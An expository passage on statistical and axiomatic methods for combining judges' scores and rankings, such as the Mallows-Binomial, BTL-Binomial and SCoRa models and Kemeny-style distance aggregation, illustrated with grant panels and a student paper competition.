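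The model thus assumes that judges are more precise, relative to the length of the scale, when the scale has more steps. An analyst can check this by comparing the variance of the scores with the variance that the binomial distribution predicts. On the worked panel the variances of the scores for A, B, C and D are 6.3, 6.3, 0.3 and 9.3, while the binomial values are 1.8, 2.3, 2.3 and 2.3. The observed variances are on average about two and a half times the binomial values, so the model gives the scores too much weight. The model fitted the 2020 grant panel, whose scale had 41 steps, much better, and Pearce and Erosheva found that its variances were roughly centred on the binomial values.

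The beta-binomial distribution is one suggestion for panels whose scores vary more than a binomial distribution predicts. It lets the binomial probability vary from one judge to the next and estimates by how much. The weight of the scores would then depend on how much the judges disagree.

### Gaps, incomplete assignments and groups of judges

The Mallows half of the model uses the order of the qualities but ignores the gaps between them. With $\theta$ at 1.18, a judge has a 76% chance of ranking the first item in the consensus above the second, whether their qualities are far apart or equal. For the worked panel, the model implies that about three judges in four would rank B above A, even though it estimates that A and B are equally good. If a third item stood between them in the consensus, the chance would rise to 88%. The Borda count also ignores the size of the gaps.

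Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, replaced this half with the Bradley-Terry-Luce family of ranking models and kept the binomial half for the scores. In the new model, called the BTL-Binomial, a judge builds a ranking from the top. At each step the judge picks one of the remaining items, with a probability proportional to $e^{\theta p_i}$:

$$P(\pi_k=\pi)=\prod_{r}\frac{e^{\theta p_{\pi(r)}}}{\sum_{j\ \text{remaining}}e^{\theta p_j}},$$

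where $\pi(r)$ is the item in place $r$. For two items, this gives

$$P(i\text{ above }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta(p_i-p_j)}}.$$

Two equally good items are now equally likely to be ranked in either order, and other items don't affect that chance. If the qualities differ by 0.1, the better item ranks higher 62% of the time when $\theta$ is 5 and 88% when it is 20.

The sum in the formula covers only the items that the judge saw, so the model suits conferences. A reviewer's ranking of five papers affects only the comparisons among those five. If a judge has a conflict of interest over a proposal, the analyst drops the proposal from that judge's set. Pearce shows that the Mallows-Binomial model can also be adapted to judges who saw different items. A single $\theta$ would then have to describe lists of different lengths, though its meaning changes with the length.

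The likelihood of the BTL-Binomial model also varies smoothly with the qualities, so the analyst does not have to search through possible orders. On the worked panel, the likelihood is highest with qualities of 0.76 for A, 0.67 for B, 0.59 for C and 0.38 for D, and $\theta$ at 7.0. These figures leave out the priors that Pearce and Erosheva add. A is now ahead, and the log-likelihood is about half a unit higher than in the best fit where A and B are equal.

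The two models therefore choose different winners from the same answers, although they treat the scores identically. In the Mallows-Binomial model, B can have the same quality as A and still benefit fully from being ranked first by two judges. In the BTL-Binomial model, B would need a clearly higher quality to make those two rankings more likely, which would make the scores less likely. In both models, the winner's lead is too small to be conclusive.

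Both models as described so far assume that all the judges are trying to measure the same quality. That assumption fails when judges have different tastes, so Pearce and Erosheva extended the BTL-Binomial to a mixture. Each judge belongs to one of several groups, and each group has its own qualities and its own $\theta$. The analyst puts a prior distribution on the number of groups rather than fixing it, and the method then alternates between assigning judges to groups, re-estimating each group's qualities, and revising the number of groups. On a 2021 grant panel with 17 judges, it put 16 in one group and the remaining judge in another.

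A Japanese survey about sushi shows why groups can be necessary. The 5,000 respondents ranked ten types and could also rate them on a five-point scale, though 74% of the possible ratings are missing. Many people gave sea urchin the best rating and many gave it the worst, so an average would describe few of them. Pearce and Erosheva found eight groups. The largest (20% of respondents) liked sea urchin best, and the smallest (5%) preferred egg. Pearce's dissertation reanalyzed the data with different prior settings for group sizes and found nine, so the number of groups depends partly on the analyst's choices, even with thousands of people. With three judges, nobody could tell whether Judge 2 represents a group or is just unusual.

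### Scores and comparisons on one scale

Joint models for scores and pairwise comparisons are older than the Mallows-Binomial. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, wanted to merge experiments in which people had judged the quality of images and videos. They give each image a hidden quality $q_i$ and use Thurstone's model for the comparisons. For the scores they assume that

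$$a\,z_{ki}+b=q_i+\text{noise},$$

where the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $ac\sigma$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one quality judgement in Thurstone's model. The constants $a$ and $b$ stretch and shift the scoring scale to fit the scale of the comparisons.

The method estimates the constant $c$ from the data, and a larger $c$ gives the scores less weight relative to the comparisons. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as a sign that people are less consistent when they score than when they compare, and they estimated 1.24 for a large set of images and 1.5 for a set of videos. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) uses the same approach with separate constants for each data set, because experiments differ in their scales and in how noisy their participants' judgments are.

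Scores can also connect items that the comparisons leave unconnected. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reanalysed data from Shah and colleagues, who had asked crowdworkers to compare the ages of people in photographs. The photographs fell into separate groups with no comparisons between them, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues could not place them all on one scale until they added the scores.

### Ratings as comparisons with a threshold

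Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, generalise this work in a model called SCoRa (Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings). The model treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item of neutral quality, called the threshold. A rating above zero counts as a win for the rated item, and a rating below zero counts as a loss. The method estimates the threshold along with the items' qualities.

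Let $w_i$ be the quality of item $i$ and $w_0$ the threshold. The probability of an answer $r$ when a judge compares items $i$ and $j$, and of a rating $t$ for item $i$, are proportional to

$$f(r)\,e^{r(w_i-w_j)}\quad\text{and}\quad g(t)\,e^{t(w_i-w_0)}.$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ describe the answers that judges would give if the two sides were equally good. If $f$ allows only the answers −1 and 1, the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, which is Bradley-Terry-Luce for pairs. Other choices allow graded answers, such as "slightly better" and "much better", or ratings with normally distributed noise.

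Fageot and colleagues add a normal prior distribution with mean 0 for every quality and for the threshold, with variances $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$. The best estimates are those that minimise the loss

$$\begin{aligned}L={}&\sum_i\frac{w_i^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{w_0^2}{2\sigma_0^2}+\sum_{\text{comparisons}}\bigl[\Lambda_f(w_i-w_j)-r(w_i-w_j)\bigr]\\&+\sum_{\text{ratings}}\bigl[\Lambda_g(w_i-w_0)-t(w_i-w_0)\bigr],\end{aligned}$$

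where $\Lambda_f(x)=\ln\int e^{xr}f(r)\,dr$, and $\Lambda_g$ is the same with $g$. (The full model can also use known features of the items, such as their topic.) The terms with $r$ and $t$ make the loss smaller when the gaps agree with the judges' answers. The $\Lambda$ terms make it larger when the gaps are bigger than the answers justify, and the squares pull every estimate towards zero.

This loss has exactly one minimum, which standard optimisation methods will find. Each $\Lambda$ function is convex, meaning it never curves downwards, and the squares curve upwards everywhere, so their sum also curves upwards everywhere. The Mallows-Binomial likelihood does not have this shape, because it jumps whenever two qualities swap order.

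Fageot and colleagues also prove that the estimates respond sensibly to changes in the data. If one comparison changes in favour of item $i$ over item $j$, then $i$'s estimated lead over $j$ cannot shrink. If one rating of an item goes up, its lead over the threshold cannot shrink. Adding a new rating raises that lead only if the rating is higher than the model predicts for the item, so a good rating can lower the estimate for an excellent item.

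The last guarantee, resilience, limits how far a few answers can move the results. In the simplest version, with both variances at 1 and all answers between −1 and 1, adding or removing one answer moves the whole set of estimates by a distance of at most 4. This limit is loose, since about 95% of true qualities lie between −2 and 2 under this prior. It prevents one judge from having unlimited influence but does not guarantee stable results. Smaller variances tighten the limit but also pull the estimates harder towards zero.

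A simple version of SCoRa can be solved by hand for the worked panel. Rescale the scores so that 0 becomes −1 and 10 becomes 1, and split each ranking into six comparisons with answers of −1 or 1. If both kinds of answer have normally distributed noise with variance 1, the loss is a sum of squares. Setting its derivatives to zero gives

$$16\,w_i=(\text{wins}_i-\text{losses}_i)+\text{total rescaled score}_i.$$

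Item A has 7 wins, 2 losses and a total rescaled score of 1.6, so its estimate is 6.6/16, or 0.41. Item B has the same record of wins and losses, but its total rescaled score is only 0.8. The threshold is −0.15.

| Estimated quality | A | B | C | D | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows-Binomial | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.37 | B |
| BTL-Binomial | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.38 | A |
| SCoRa, simple version | 0.41 | 0.36 | −0.14 | −0.49 | A |

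SCoRa's estimates are on a different scale from the others, so only their order and relative gaps are comparable. An item's wins minus its losses rises linearly with its Borda count. When every judge scores and ranks every item, this version of SCoRa therefore adds a Borda count to a total score, as a data-fusion formula might. A and B tie on the Borda count, so their order depends on the scores. The relative weight of the Borda count and the total score here comes from assuming equal noise variances.

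### Are one judge's two answers independent?

All three models assume that, once the true qualities are known, a judge's scores provide no further information about that judge's ranking. As a result, the Mallows-Binomial likelihood does not depend on which ranking is paired with which scores. If Judges 1 and 2 exchanged rankings and kept their scores, every estimate would stay the same. Pearce and Erosheva present it as an advantage that the model also works when different people provide the scores and the rankings.

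An organiser can test whether judges' rankings and scores are independent by matching each ranking with different judges' scores and counting the contradictions. On the worked panel, the judges' rankings contradict their own scores on one pair of items. The six ways to match the three rankings with the three sets of scores produce 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 6 contradictions, an average of 4. The real matching has the fewest, but that would happen one time in six if rankings and scores were independent, so three judges are too few to show whether they are. With a larger panel, an organiser could run the same test using thousands of random matchings.

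A judge's rankings and scores may still be related even if they often contradict each other. Pearce reports that only one of the 13 judges who gave rankings on the 2021 grant panel ranked the proposals in complete agreement with their own scores. Those judges' rankings could still be much closer to their own scores than to their colleagues' scores.

A judge's ranking and scores are likely to be dependent because both usually come from one opinion and share its errors. The problem is worst when organisers require the two to agree, and Pearce advises that the models may then be unsuitable. The Canadian grant programme comes close to this case, since its reviewers began their rankings from the order of their scores.

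A simplified calculation shows the effect on the uncertainty. Suppose that a judge's two answers are equally precise measurements of an item's quality, each with error variance $v$, and that their errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{v(1+\rho)}{2},$$

whereas a model that assumes independence uses $v/2$. Its intervals are too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\rho}$. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the correct interval is 1.34 times as wide. If the ranking only repeats the scores, it is 1.41 times as wide.

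Leniency causes a similar problem across items, because a lenient judge's scores all share the same error. Suppose three judges each score 20 items of quality 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and their leniency varies with a standard deviation of one point. The binomial model treats the 60 scores as independent and gives their average a standard error of 0.19. The correct figure is about 0.61, because scoring more items does not average out a judge's leniency. This matters most to a funder with a minimum standard. If every judge scores every item, leniency has less effect on the order of the items, because it raises or lowers all their scores together.

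The bootstrap partly avoids both problems because it resamples whole judges, which keeps each judge's leniency and two answers together. But it needs a reasonable number of judges. With three, the bootstrap standard error of a mean is nearly a fifth too small on average, even when all the answers are independent. Intervals that come directly from the likelihood, including the Bayesian ones for the BTL-Binomial model, do not correct for either problem.

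The standard way to correct for leniency is to include an effect for each judge. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) models each rating as the sum of a paper's effect, a judge's effect and noise. The judge's effect measures that judge's severity, and the model also estimates how much severity varies across the panel. It covers only ratings, but a joint model of ratings and rankings could include the same judge effect. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues include one in their description of how people rate, but the likelihood they fit has a single shift $b$ for everyone.

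To handle one opinion expressed twice, a model has to give each judge their own opinion of each item. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) does this for pairwise comparisons. In that model, judge $k$'s opinion of item $i$ is

$$\gamma_k\mu_i+u_k\cdot v_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the consensus quality and $\gamma_k$ is how sharply the judge responds to it. The product $u_k\cdot v_i$ describes how the judge departs from the consensus in a systematic way, for example by caring more about code than the others do.

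A joint version would treat a judge's scores and ranking as two noisy reports of the judge's personal opinion. The reports would be independent given that opinion but not given the consensus, so the second report would add little evidence about the group. Having both from the same judge would help fit the model, because errors that appear in both probably come from the opinion, while errors that appear in only one probably come from the reporting. The model would have many more unknowns, though, too many to estimate from a panel of three judges.

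## Finding the consensus closest to every judge's scores and ranking

Operations researchers have developed a method that combines rankings and scores without assuming anything about how judges make errors, so it has far fewer unknowns than a model of each judge's personal opinions. They define one distance between rankings and another between sets of scores. The group result is the set of scores with the smallest total distance from all the judges' answers, along with the ranking those scores imply. The Kemeny consensus already works this way for rankings alone.

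### The distance between two rankings

Many formulas could measure how far apart two rankings are. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell chose theirs by listing conditions, or axioms, that a sensible distance should meet, and proving that only one formula meets them all. Can and Storcken (2013) restate the five axioms in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*.

The distance must be a metric, meaning it is zero only for identical rankings, the same in both directions, and never more than the total distance through a third ranking. Betweenness requires that if one ranking lies between two others, its distances to them add up to the distance between them. Neutrality means that renaming the items doesn't change the distance. Reducibility means that items in the same order at the top or bottom of both rankings don't affect the distance. Normalisation sets the smallest nonzero distance to 1.

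Can and Storcken prove that the other four axioms already imply reducibility. A central step uses just three items. By neutrality, the cost of swapping two neighbours can depend only on their places, so let it be $c_1$ for first and second place and $c_2$ for second and third. The order A, B, C becomes C, B, A by either of two routes:

- A, B, C → B, A, C → B, C, A → C, B, A, which costs $c_1+c_2+c_1$
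- A, B, C → A, C, B → C, A, B → C, B, A, which costs $c_2+c_1+c_2$

All the rankings on both routes lie between the start and the end, so by betweenness the total length of each route equals the distance from start to end, and $c_1=c_2$. Every swap of neighbours therefore moves a ranking the same distance, wherever the swap happens, and the distance between two rankings is proportional to the number of reversed pairs.

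The result is the Kendall distance, extended so that a pair tied in one ranking but not in the other counts as half a reversal. Kemeny and Snell double these values, counting a reversal as 2 and such a tie as 1. A prize jury might want a swap at the top of the list to count more than one at the bottom. Researchers have proposed distances that do this, but those distances violate one of the axioms.

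Cook, Kress and Seiford (1986), in *An axiomatic approach to distance on partial orderings*, extended the distance to pairs that a judge never compared. Under their axioms, the distance from an uncompared pair to any ranking of it, including a tie, is half the distance between opposite rankings. A judge who skipped a pair therefore adds the same amount to the total distance however the group ranks it, and has no influence on that pair.

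### The distance between two sets of scores

In *Ordinal Ranking with Intensity of Preference* (1985), Wade Cook and Moshe Kress use an example to show why the strength of preferences matters. Six members of a committee think candidate 1 is slightly better than candidate 2, and four think candidate 2 is much better. If the six had the strong preference and the four the slight one, every member's ranking would stay the same, but Cook and Kress argue that the group result should differ.

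Their distance compares the gaps between items. For each pair it takes the gap in one judge's scores, subtracts the gap in the other's, and adds up the absolute differences:

$$d(a,b)=\sum_{i<j}\bigl|(a_i-a_j)-(b_i-b_j)\bigr|.$$

If Judge 3 on the worked panel took two points off every score, the gaps between scores would not change, and neither would any distance. The distance therefore corrects for a judge's overall harshness or leniency, but not for range, because a judge who uses a wide range still has larger gaps than the others.

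The absolute values do limit the influence of a wide range. The judges' gaps between A and B (A's score minus B's) are −1, +6 and −1. If the group gap is $x$, this pair adds

$$|x+1|+|x-6|+|x+1|$$

to the total distance. This is smallest at $x=-1$, where it equals 7, so the pair taken alone favours B by one point. The mean gap is +1.33, which favours A and has a distance of 9.33. If Judge 2 had put A nine points ahead instead of six, the mean gap would rise to 2.33, while the best gap would stay at −1.

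The best gaps for the six pairs, each found separately, are inconsistent. They put A one point behind B, B level with C, and A one point ahead of C, but the first two gaps imply that A is one point behind C. The scores that come closest overall put B and C level, A one point below them, and D two points below A, which are exactly Judge 3's gaps. C finishes above A, although every judge ranked A above C and only Judge 3 scored C higher than A.

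### Judges who saw different items

Judges who score more items produce more pairs, and would have more influence on a simple sum. Moreno-Centeno and Escobedo, in *Axiomatic aggregation of incomplete rankings*, adapted the ranking distance to judges who ranked different subsets. The adapted distance covers only the items that a judge ranked and divides by the largest value it could have. For judge $k$, who ranked $n_k$ items,

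$$d_{\text{rank}}=\frac{\text{reversed pairs}+\tfrac12\,\text{pairs tied in one ranking only}}{n_k(n_k-1)/2}.$$

For scores on a scale of range $R$, which is 10 on the worked panel, the equivalent is

$$d_{\text{score}}=\frac{1}{2R\,\lceil n_k/2\rceil\lfloor n_k/2\rfloor}\sum_{i<j}\bigl|(x_i-x_j)-(z_{ki}-z_{kj})\bigr|,$$

where $x_i$ is the group score of item $i$, $z_{ki}$ is the judge's score, and the sum covers the pairs that the judge scored. The brackets round $n_k/2$ up and down. Both distances run from 0 to 1. The score distance reaches 1 only if one side gives half the items the top score and the rest the bottom score, and the other side does the reverse.

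Fishbain and Moreno-Centeno (2016), in *Self Calibrated Wireless Distributed Environmental Sensory Networks*, proved that this is the only score distance that meets their six axioms, most of which resemble Kemeny and Snell's. Of the others, one requires that only items scored on both sides count, and another requires that, when no gap differs by more than one point, the distance is proportional to the number of gaps that differ. Their judges were cheap air-pollution sensors, each with a roughly constant error, like a judge who is always two points too harsh.

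The normalisation gives every judge the same total influence, so each comparison by a judge with a short list counts for more. A reversed pair counts as 1/3 for a judge who ranked three papers but 1/10 for one who ranked five. Fishbain and Moreno-Centeno defend this by arguing that a sensor with more measurements is not necessarily more accurate. That is reasonable if the main errors are shared across all of a judge's comparisons. If each comparison has its own independent error, a judge who made ten comparisons has provided more evidence than one who made three, and the normalisation wastes some of it.

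### Combining the two distances

Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno add the two distances and look for the group scores $x$ that minimise

$$\sum_k d_{\text{score}}(z_k,x)+\sum_k d_{\text{rank}}(\pi_k,\operatorname{rank}(x)),$$

where $\operatorname{rank}(x)$ is the order that the group scores produce. The group's ranking and scores therefore cannot contradict each other, although a judge's can.

The table compares four possible results for the worked panel, in points above D. The last three use whole points.

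| | A | B | C | Distance from scores | Distance from rankings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean scores | 4 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.442 | 0.750 | 1.192 |
| Closest to the scores alone | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.400 | 1.083 | 1.483 |
| Best result with A alone in first place | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.463 | 0.667 | 1.129 |
| Closest to both | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.425 | 0.500 | 0.925 |

The joint result is the Kemeny order B, A, C, D. Including the rankings moves C from a tie for first to third and leaves the group scores only slightly further from the judges' scores.

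The total distance depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same number to every group score does not change it. If a funder has a minimum standard, the organiser therefore has to set the level of the scores afterwards. Fishbain and Moreno-Centeno add the constant that brings the results closest to the original measurements. On the worked panel, if closeness means the total absolute difference, the constant is 5 and the scores become B 8, A 7, C 6 and D 5. D would then pass a threshold of 5, although its mean score was 3.67. The judges' leniency also affects this constant, so the correction for harsh judges helps with the order but not with the threshold.

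### The 2007 student paper competition

In the student paper competition, each paper had only three to five reviews, so its average score depended heavily on which judges read it. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno used each judge's ranking of the papers and scores for their contribution to the field. The head judge, Jérémie Gallien, used their method to aggregate the evaluations.

The joint result has the papers in seven levels. Paper 57 is alone in first place, and six papers are tied for second. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno illustrate the effect of the rankings with papers 14 and 54, which no judge had compared directly.

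| | Score | Judge's average score | Place in judge's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 14 | 6 | 4.50 | 1 |
| | 6 | 4.25 | 1 |
| | 7 | 5.25 | 1 |
| | 4 | 5.75 | 4 |
| | 5 | 7.00 | 4 |
| Paper 54 | 5 | 3.60 | 1 |
| | 4 | 5.25 | 4 |
| | 6 | 4.00 | 1 |
| | 7 | 4.75 | 1 |

With scores alone, paper 14 tied for the best group score, at 7.5, and paper 54 got 7. With both scores and rankings, paper 54 tied for second place and paper 14 for eighth. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno consider this fairer, because one 5 came from a judge whose average was 7.00 and another from a judge whose average was 3.60. When they divided each score by the judge's average, paper 54 got 1.28 and paper 14 got 1.10.

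That check uses only scores, so some of the evidence for paper 54 came from them. Absolute differences give little weight to the two judges who placed paper 14 well below their average, which may be why the scores-only method missed it.

The method also shows which evaluations fit the group result worst. One example is paper 38, which four of its five judges ranked last and the fifth, Judge 9, ranked second. Judge 9 also ranked paper 10 last, although three of that paper's other judges ranked it first. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno suggest that the judges of these two papers discuss them. An organiser can use the method to find such disagreements without accepting its final order.

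In *An axiomatic distance methodology for aggregating multimodal evaluations*, Escobedo, Moreno-Centeno and Yasmin (2022) reanalysed the competition. They used each judge's average over six criteria instead of the single score for contribution, and group scores in steps of 0.01. Paper 57 came first again. Paper 27, which had the best group score when they used scores alone, fell to 14th.

Scores alone put paper 54 ahead of paper 57, by 9.1 to 8.7. Combining the scores with the rankings reversed the order, with 10.0 for paper 57 and 9.99 for paper 54. That gap is the smallest the scale allows, so it shows only that the rankings put paper 57 ahead. The one judge who read both papers ranked paper 57 first and paper 54 fourth.

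Both studies conclude that the joint result represents the judges better than scores alone. If the measure is the combined distance, this is true by definition, because the method picks the result that minimizes that distance. Nobody knows the true order of the papers, so the competition cannot show that the joint result is more accurate.

### Tests with a known order

To test accuracy, Escobedo and colleagues simulated 40 items with a known order. Between 30 and 90 judges each ranked and scored four to eight of them, with the rankings drawn from the Mallows model. The judges used the scoring scale differently from one another, and in one version 55% of them were pessimistic and used only its lower part. On average, each judge's ranking and scores disagreed on about 6% of pairs, similar to the real competition.

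Escobedo and colleagues compared an exact solution to the joint problem, a faster approximation of it, and a method that uses scores alone. The exact version counts a full reversal whenever the group puts two items in the opposite order from a judge, however small the gap. The approximation counts nothing if the judge's preferred item leads by at least one step of the group scale, half a reversal if the two items tie, and another half for each step the preferred item is behind.

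The table gives the average distance from the true order, as a percentage of the maximum, when 55% of the judges were pessimistic. The second column is the chance that a judge correctly orders two items that are neighbours among those the judge saw.

| Judges | Chance of ordering neighbours correctly | Joint, exact | Joint, approximate | Scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 91% | 6.3 | 6.5 | 11.6 |
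| 30 | 67% | 21.8 | 22.0 | 23.4 |
| 30 | 56% | 38.1 | 37.9 | 37.8 |
| 90 | 91% | 1.7 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 90 | 67% | 11.7 | 16.6 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 56% | 29.8 | 31.7 | 29.6 |

With 90 accurate judges, the exact method got about 13 of the 780 pairs wrong, compared with 51 for scores alone. This advantage shrinks as the judges become less reliable and disappears when they are close to guessing. With 90 judges, the approximation was much better than scores alone, as Escobedo and colleagues describe it, only when the judges were fairly accurate, and it did worse than scores alone when their accuracy was 67%.

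The comparison leaves out rankings alone, the method that matters most for a panel deciding whether to collect scores as well as rankings. Escobedo and colleagues excluded it because they thought it would have an inherent advantage at recovering an order. It does have one in their data, because they generated each judge's ranking first, then turned the places into scores and added random errors. The scores therefore contain no evidence about the true order that the rankings lack. The test shows that adding rankings to scores can help, but it could not have shown any benefit from adding scores to rankings.

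### The cost of an exact answer

The joint problem is NP-hard because it includes an NP-hard problem, the Kemeny problem for incomplete rankings, as a special case. When each judge scores only one item, there are no gaps between scores, so the score distance is always zero and only the Kemeny problem remains. With scores alone, an efficient network-flow algorithm solves the problem.

The exact method takes longer when the judges disagree more. In the simulations with 90 judges, it took an average of 39 seconds when the judges were most accurate and almost two hours when they were least accurate. In a separate test with 55 items, it usually reached a two-hour limit once the chance of ordering neighbouring items correctly fell to about 63%. The approximate method and the scores-only method took less than a second.

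A panel judging four items can check every possible order, since there are only 75, including ties. A conference with thousands of papers would have to use the approximation, which did worse than scores alone in some of the simulations.

### Equal weights without a common unit

Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno normalise both distances to weight scores and rankings equally, and they let an organiser choose other weights. But dividing each distance by its maximum does not give scores and rankings the same influence. On the worked panel, one reversed pair adds 1/6 to the total and a one-point difference in one gap adds 1/80, so one reversal counts as much as about 13 points of difference between gaps.

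For this reason, the rankings dominate the panel's result. With group scores in whole points, the rankings would have to count less than one-twentieth as much as the scores before a different order came out best. In the competition, the joint result's total distance from the judges' scores was 8.17, compared with 7.36 for the scores-only result, and its distance from their rankings was 13.93, compared with 13.85 for the rankings-only result. Combining the two therefore added about ten times as much distance from the scores as from the rankings. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno call this a very good compromise, but another normalisation would have produced a different one.

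Unlike some of the statistical models, the distance method does not estimate how noisy each kind of answer is, so it cannot use the data to correct a poor choice of weights. The sum also counts a judge's opinion twice if the ranking just repeats the scores.

### No measure of uncertainty

The smallest total distance does not show how secure the result is. On the worked panel, B wins with a total of 0.925, against 1.129 for the best result with A alone in first place, but the method gives no way to judge whether a lead of 0.204 is large. If Judge 3 had ranked A above B and changed nothing else, A would have won with a similar total of 0.963. Pearce and Erosheva, by contrast, can report intervals for their Mallows-Binomial model.

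An organiser could bootstrap the judges, solving the problem again for each resample. This is quick with the approximation but could take weeks with the exact method on a large, divided panel.

Escobedo and colleagues aim only to represent the evaluations they are given, and they expect the result to change if more are added, even duplicates. That suits a prize jury with the final say, because the jury doesn't represent a wider group. But conference reviewers are a small sample of the people who could have read each paper, and another sample might have chosen differently.

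## Do a judge's ranking and scores say different things?

If a judge's ranking only repeats the order of the scores, converting it does no harm and collecting it wastes the judge's time. Wang and Shi come close to assuming this. In the model behind their simulations, a reviewer gives each paper a provisional score, ranks the papers, and then adjusts the scores just enough to fit the ranking. A separate ranking could break ties between these scores but could never reverse their order. Wang and Shi see no need for a new review system because a conference can derive each reviewer's ranking from the scores. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for coping with the growing number of conference papers, also argues that rankings are not inherently more informative than scores, and that their advantage is mostly that they save time.

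Judges who give both scores and a ranking sometimes rank an item above one they scored higher. How an organiser should use the ranking depends on how often this happens and why.

### A grant panel in autumn 2020

In autumn 2020, nine judges reviewed 18 proposals for the American Institute of Biological Sciences. They discussed the proposals one at a time and scored each one openly, from 1.0 for the best to 5.0 for the worst, in steps of 0.1. After the last discussion, each judge was asked to privately rank their top six proposals, without ties. Two judges gave no ranking and one ranked only five proposals, for reasons such as child care during the pandemic.

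For each of the seven judges who gave a ranking, Pearce and Erosheva counted the pairs that the judge ranked in the opposite order from their scores, leaving out pairs with equal scores. These counts, called Kendall distances, were 2, 4, 4, 5, 7, 11 and 22, so no judge's ranking was fully consistent with their scores.

A top six out of 18 orders 87 pairs, and a ranking unrelated to the scores would reverse about half of them. The median judge, with a distance of 5, reversed about 6%. The seven judges together reversed 55 of roughly 600 pairs, or 9%. Pearce and Erosheva call this disagreement substantial. It does show that rankings do more than repeat scores, but the other 91% of the ranked pairs either followed the scores or broke a tie.

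One judge accounts for 22 of the 55 reversals. This is almost certainly the judge whose top six included proposals 3, 8 and 16, which all had poor average scores. Nobody on the panel scored proposal 8 better than 3.9, so this judge gave it a 3.9 or worse and later ranked it in the top six. The institute's guidance describes a proposal scored 4 as having "numerous major weaknesses and shortcomings".

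### Five analyses of the same answers

Pearce and Erosheva analysed the panel with their joint Mallows-Binomial model and four simpler methods. They obtained 90% intervals for each proposal's rank by resampling the judges 200 times.

| Analysis | Data | Estimated order | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | Scores and rankings as given | 7, 14, 1, 6, 10, 15, 18, 13, then the rest | Wider where judges disagree or their two answers conflict |
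| Converted scores | Scores, plus rankings turned into scores by reassignment | Similar to the joint model | Narrow |
| Scores only | Scores | Similar to the joint model | Generally less precise, but sometimes narrower than the joint model's |
| Converted rankings | Rankings, plus scores sorted into rankings with ties broken at random | Differs, mainly from seventh place down | Wider than the joint model's in the top places |
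| Rankings only | Top-six rankings | Differs, mainly from seventh place down | Wider still, and very wide for proposals that few or no judges ranked |

The joint model's estimates for the first eight proposals are all different, so the model didn't merge any of them to fit the rankings. Each estimate therefore equals the proposal's mean score, and the first eight proposals are in order of mean score. The rankings changed the order only lower down. For example, proposal 5 placed above proposal 9 despite a slightly worse mean score. If the institute had funded the first six proposals, it would have chosen the same six with or without the rankings.

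This doesn't prove that the rankings contained little useful information, because the Mallows-Binomial model gives scores a lot of weight when the scale is this long. A model that weighted the scores and rankings differently might have moved more proposals.

Pearce and Erosheva would use the intervals to decide which proposals to fund. If the institute could fund six, they would choose 7, 14, 1 and 6, and then two of 10, 15 and 13, either by estimated place or by lottery. They leave out proposal 18, although it comes one place ahead of 13, presumably because its interval does not reach the top six.

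Nobody knows the true order of the proposals, so Pearce and Erosheva assess the five analyses by whether the results look plausible. They approve of the joint model's interval of first to second place for proposals 7 and 14. Five of the seven judges ranked proposal 7 first and it had the best mean score, but 14 was close behind. They also approve of the wide interval for proposal 3, from 7th to 17th, because its scores ran from 2.5 to 4.5 and one judge ranked it fourth. They object that the scores-only intervals are too narrow for proposals that the judges scored similarly but ranked differently.

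That standard favours the joint model, because it counts an interval as right when it reflects both kinds of data. A more neutral test would leave out one judge, fit each model to the others, and compare how well the models predict that judge's answers, though seven rankings are few for this. Two of the criticisms are valid without any appeal to plausibility. Adding converted scores to the originals counts each judge twice, which makes the intervals too narrow. The rankings-only analysis cannot separate proposals 2, 4, 9, 11 and 17, because no judge ranked them. The short list causes that problem, and full rankings would remove it.

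### A second panel in 2020

Gallo and colleagues describe another of the institute's 2020 panels, in which 12 reviewers assessed 28 proposals for two-year awards of $100,000 to $150,000. The programme usually funds about one proposal in ten, so the organisers expected to fund three and asked reviewers to rank twice as many. After the panel had scored every proposal, the organisers locked the score sheets, showed the reviewers each proposal's average score, and asked which six they most wanted funded. Ten reviewers answered, and together they named only 11 proposals.

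The rankings again had little effect on the order. In the joint model, proposal 6 dropped from ninth place to twelfth, and two ties disappeared. The mean scores of the four proposals in ninth to twelfth place were within 0.03 points of each other on the five-point scale.

The rankings had a much larger effect on the uncertainty at the top. Proposal 17 had a mean score of 1.46, and proposals 19 and 25 both had 1.50. When Gallo and colleagues resampled the judges and used only the scores, proposal 17 came first 99.7% of the time. With the rankings included, it came first 57.6% of the time, 19 came first 32.8% and 25 came first 9.6%. The scores alone did not show how divided the judges were about the best proposal. This would matter to an agency with one award but not to one with three, because the same three proposals were on top in both analyses.

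### The NIPS 2016 rankings

The NIPS 2016 experiment is much larger, but its scores and rankings are harder to compare because reviewers gave no overall score. They scored each paper on technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity, and had to weigh these criteria against each other only when ranking. Shah and colleagues took the median of each reviewer's four scores for each paper and found that it agreed with the reviewer's ranking for about 90% of pairs of papers. The rate of disagreement is close to the 9% on the grant panel.

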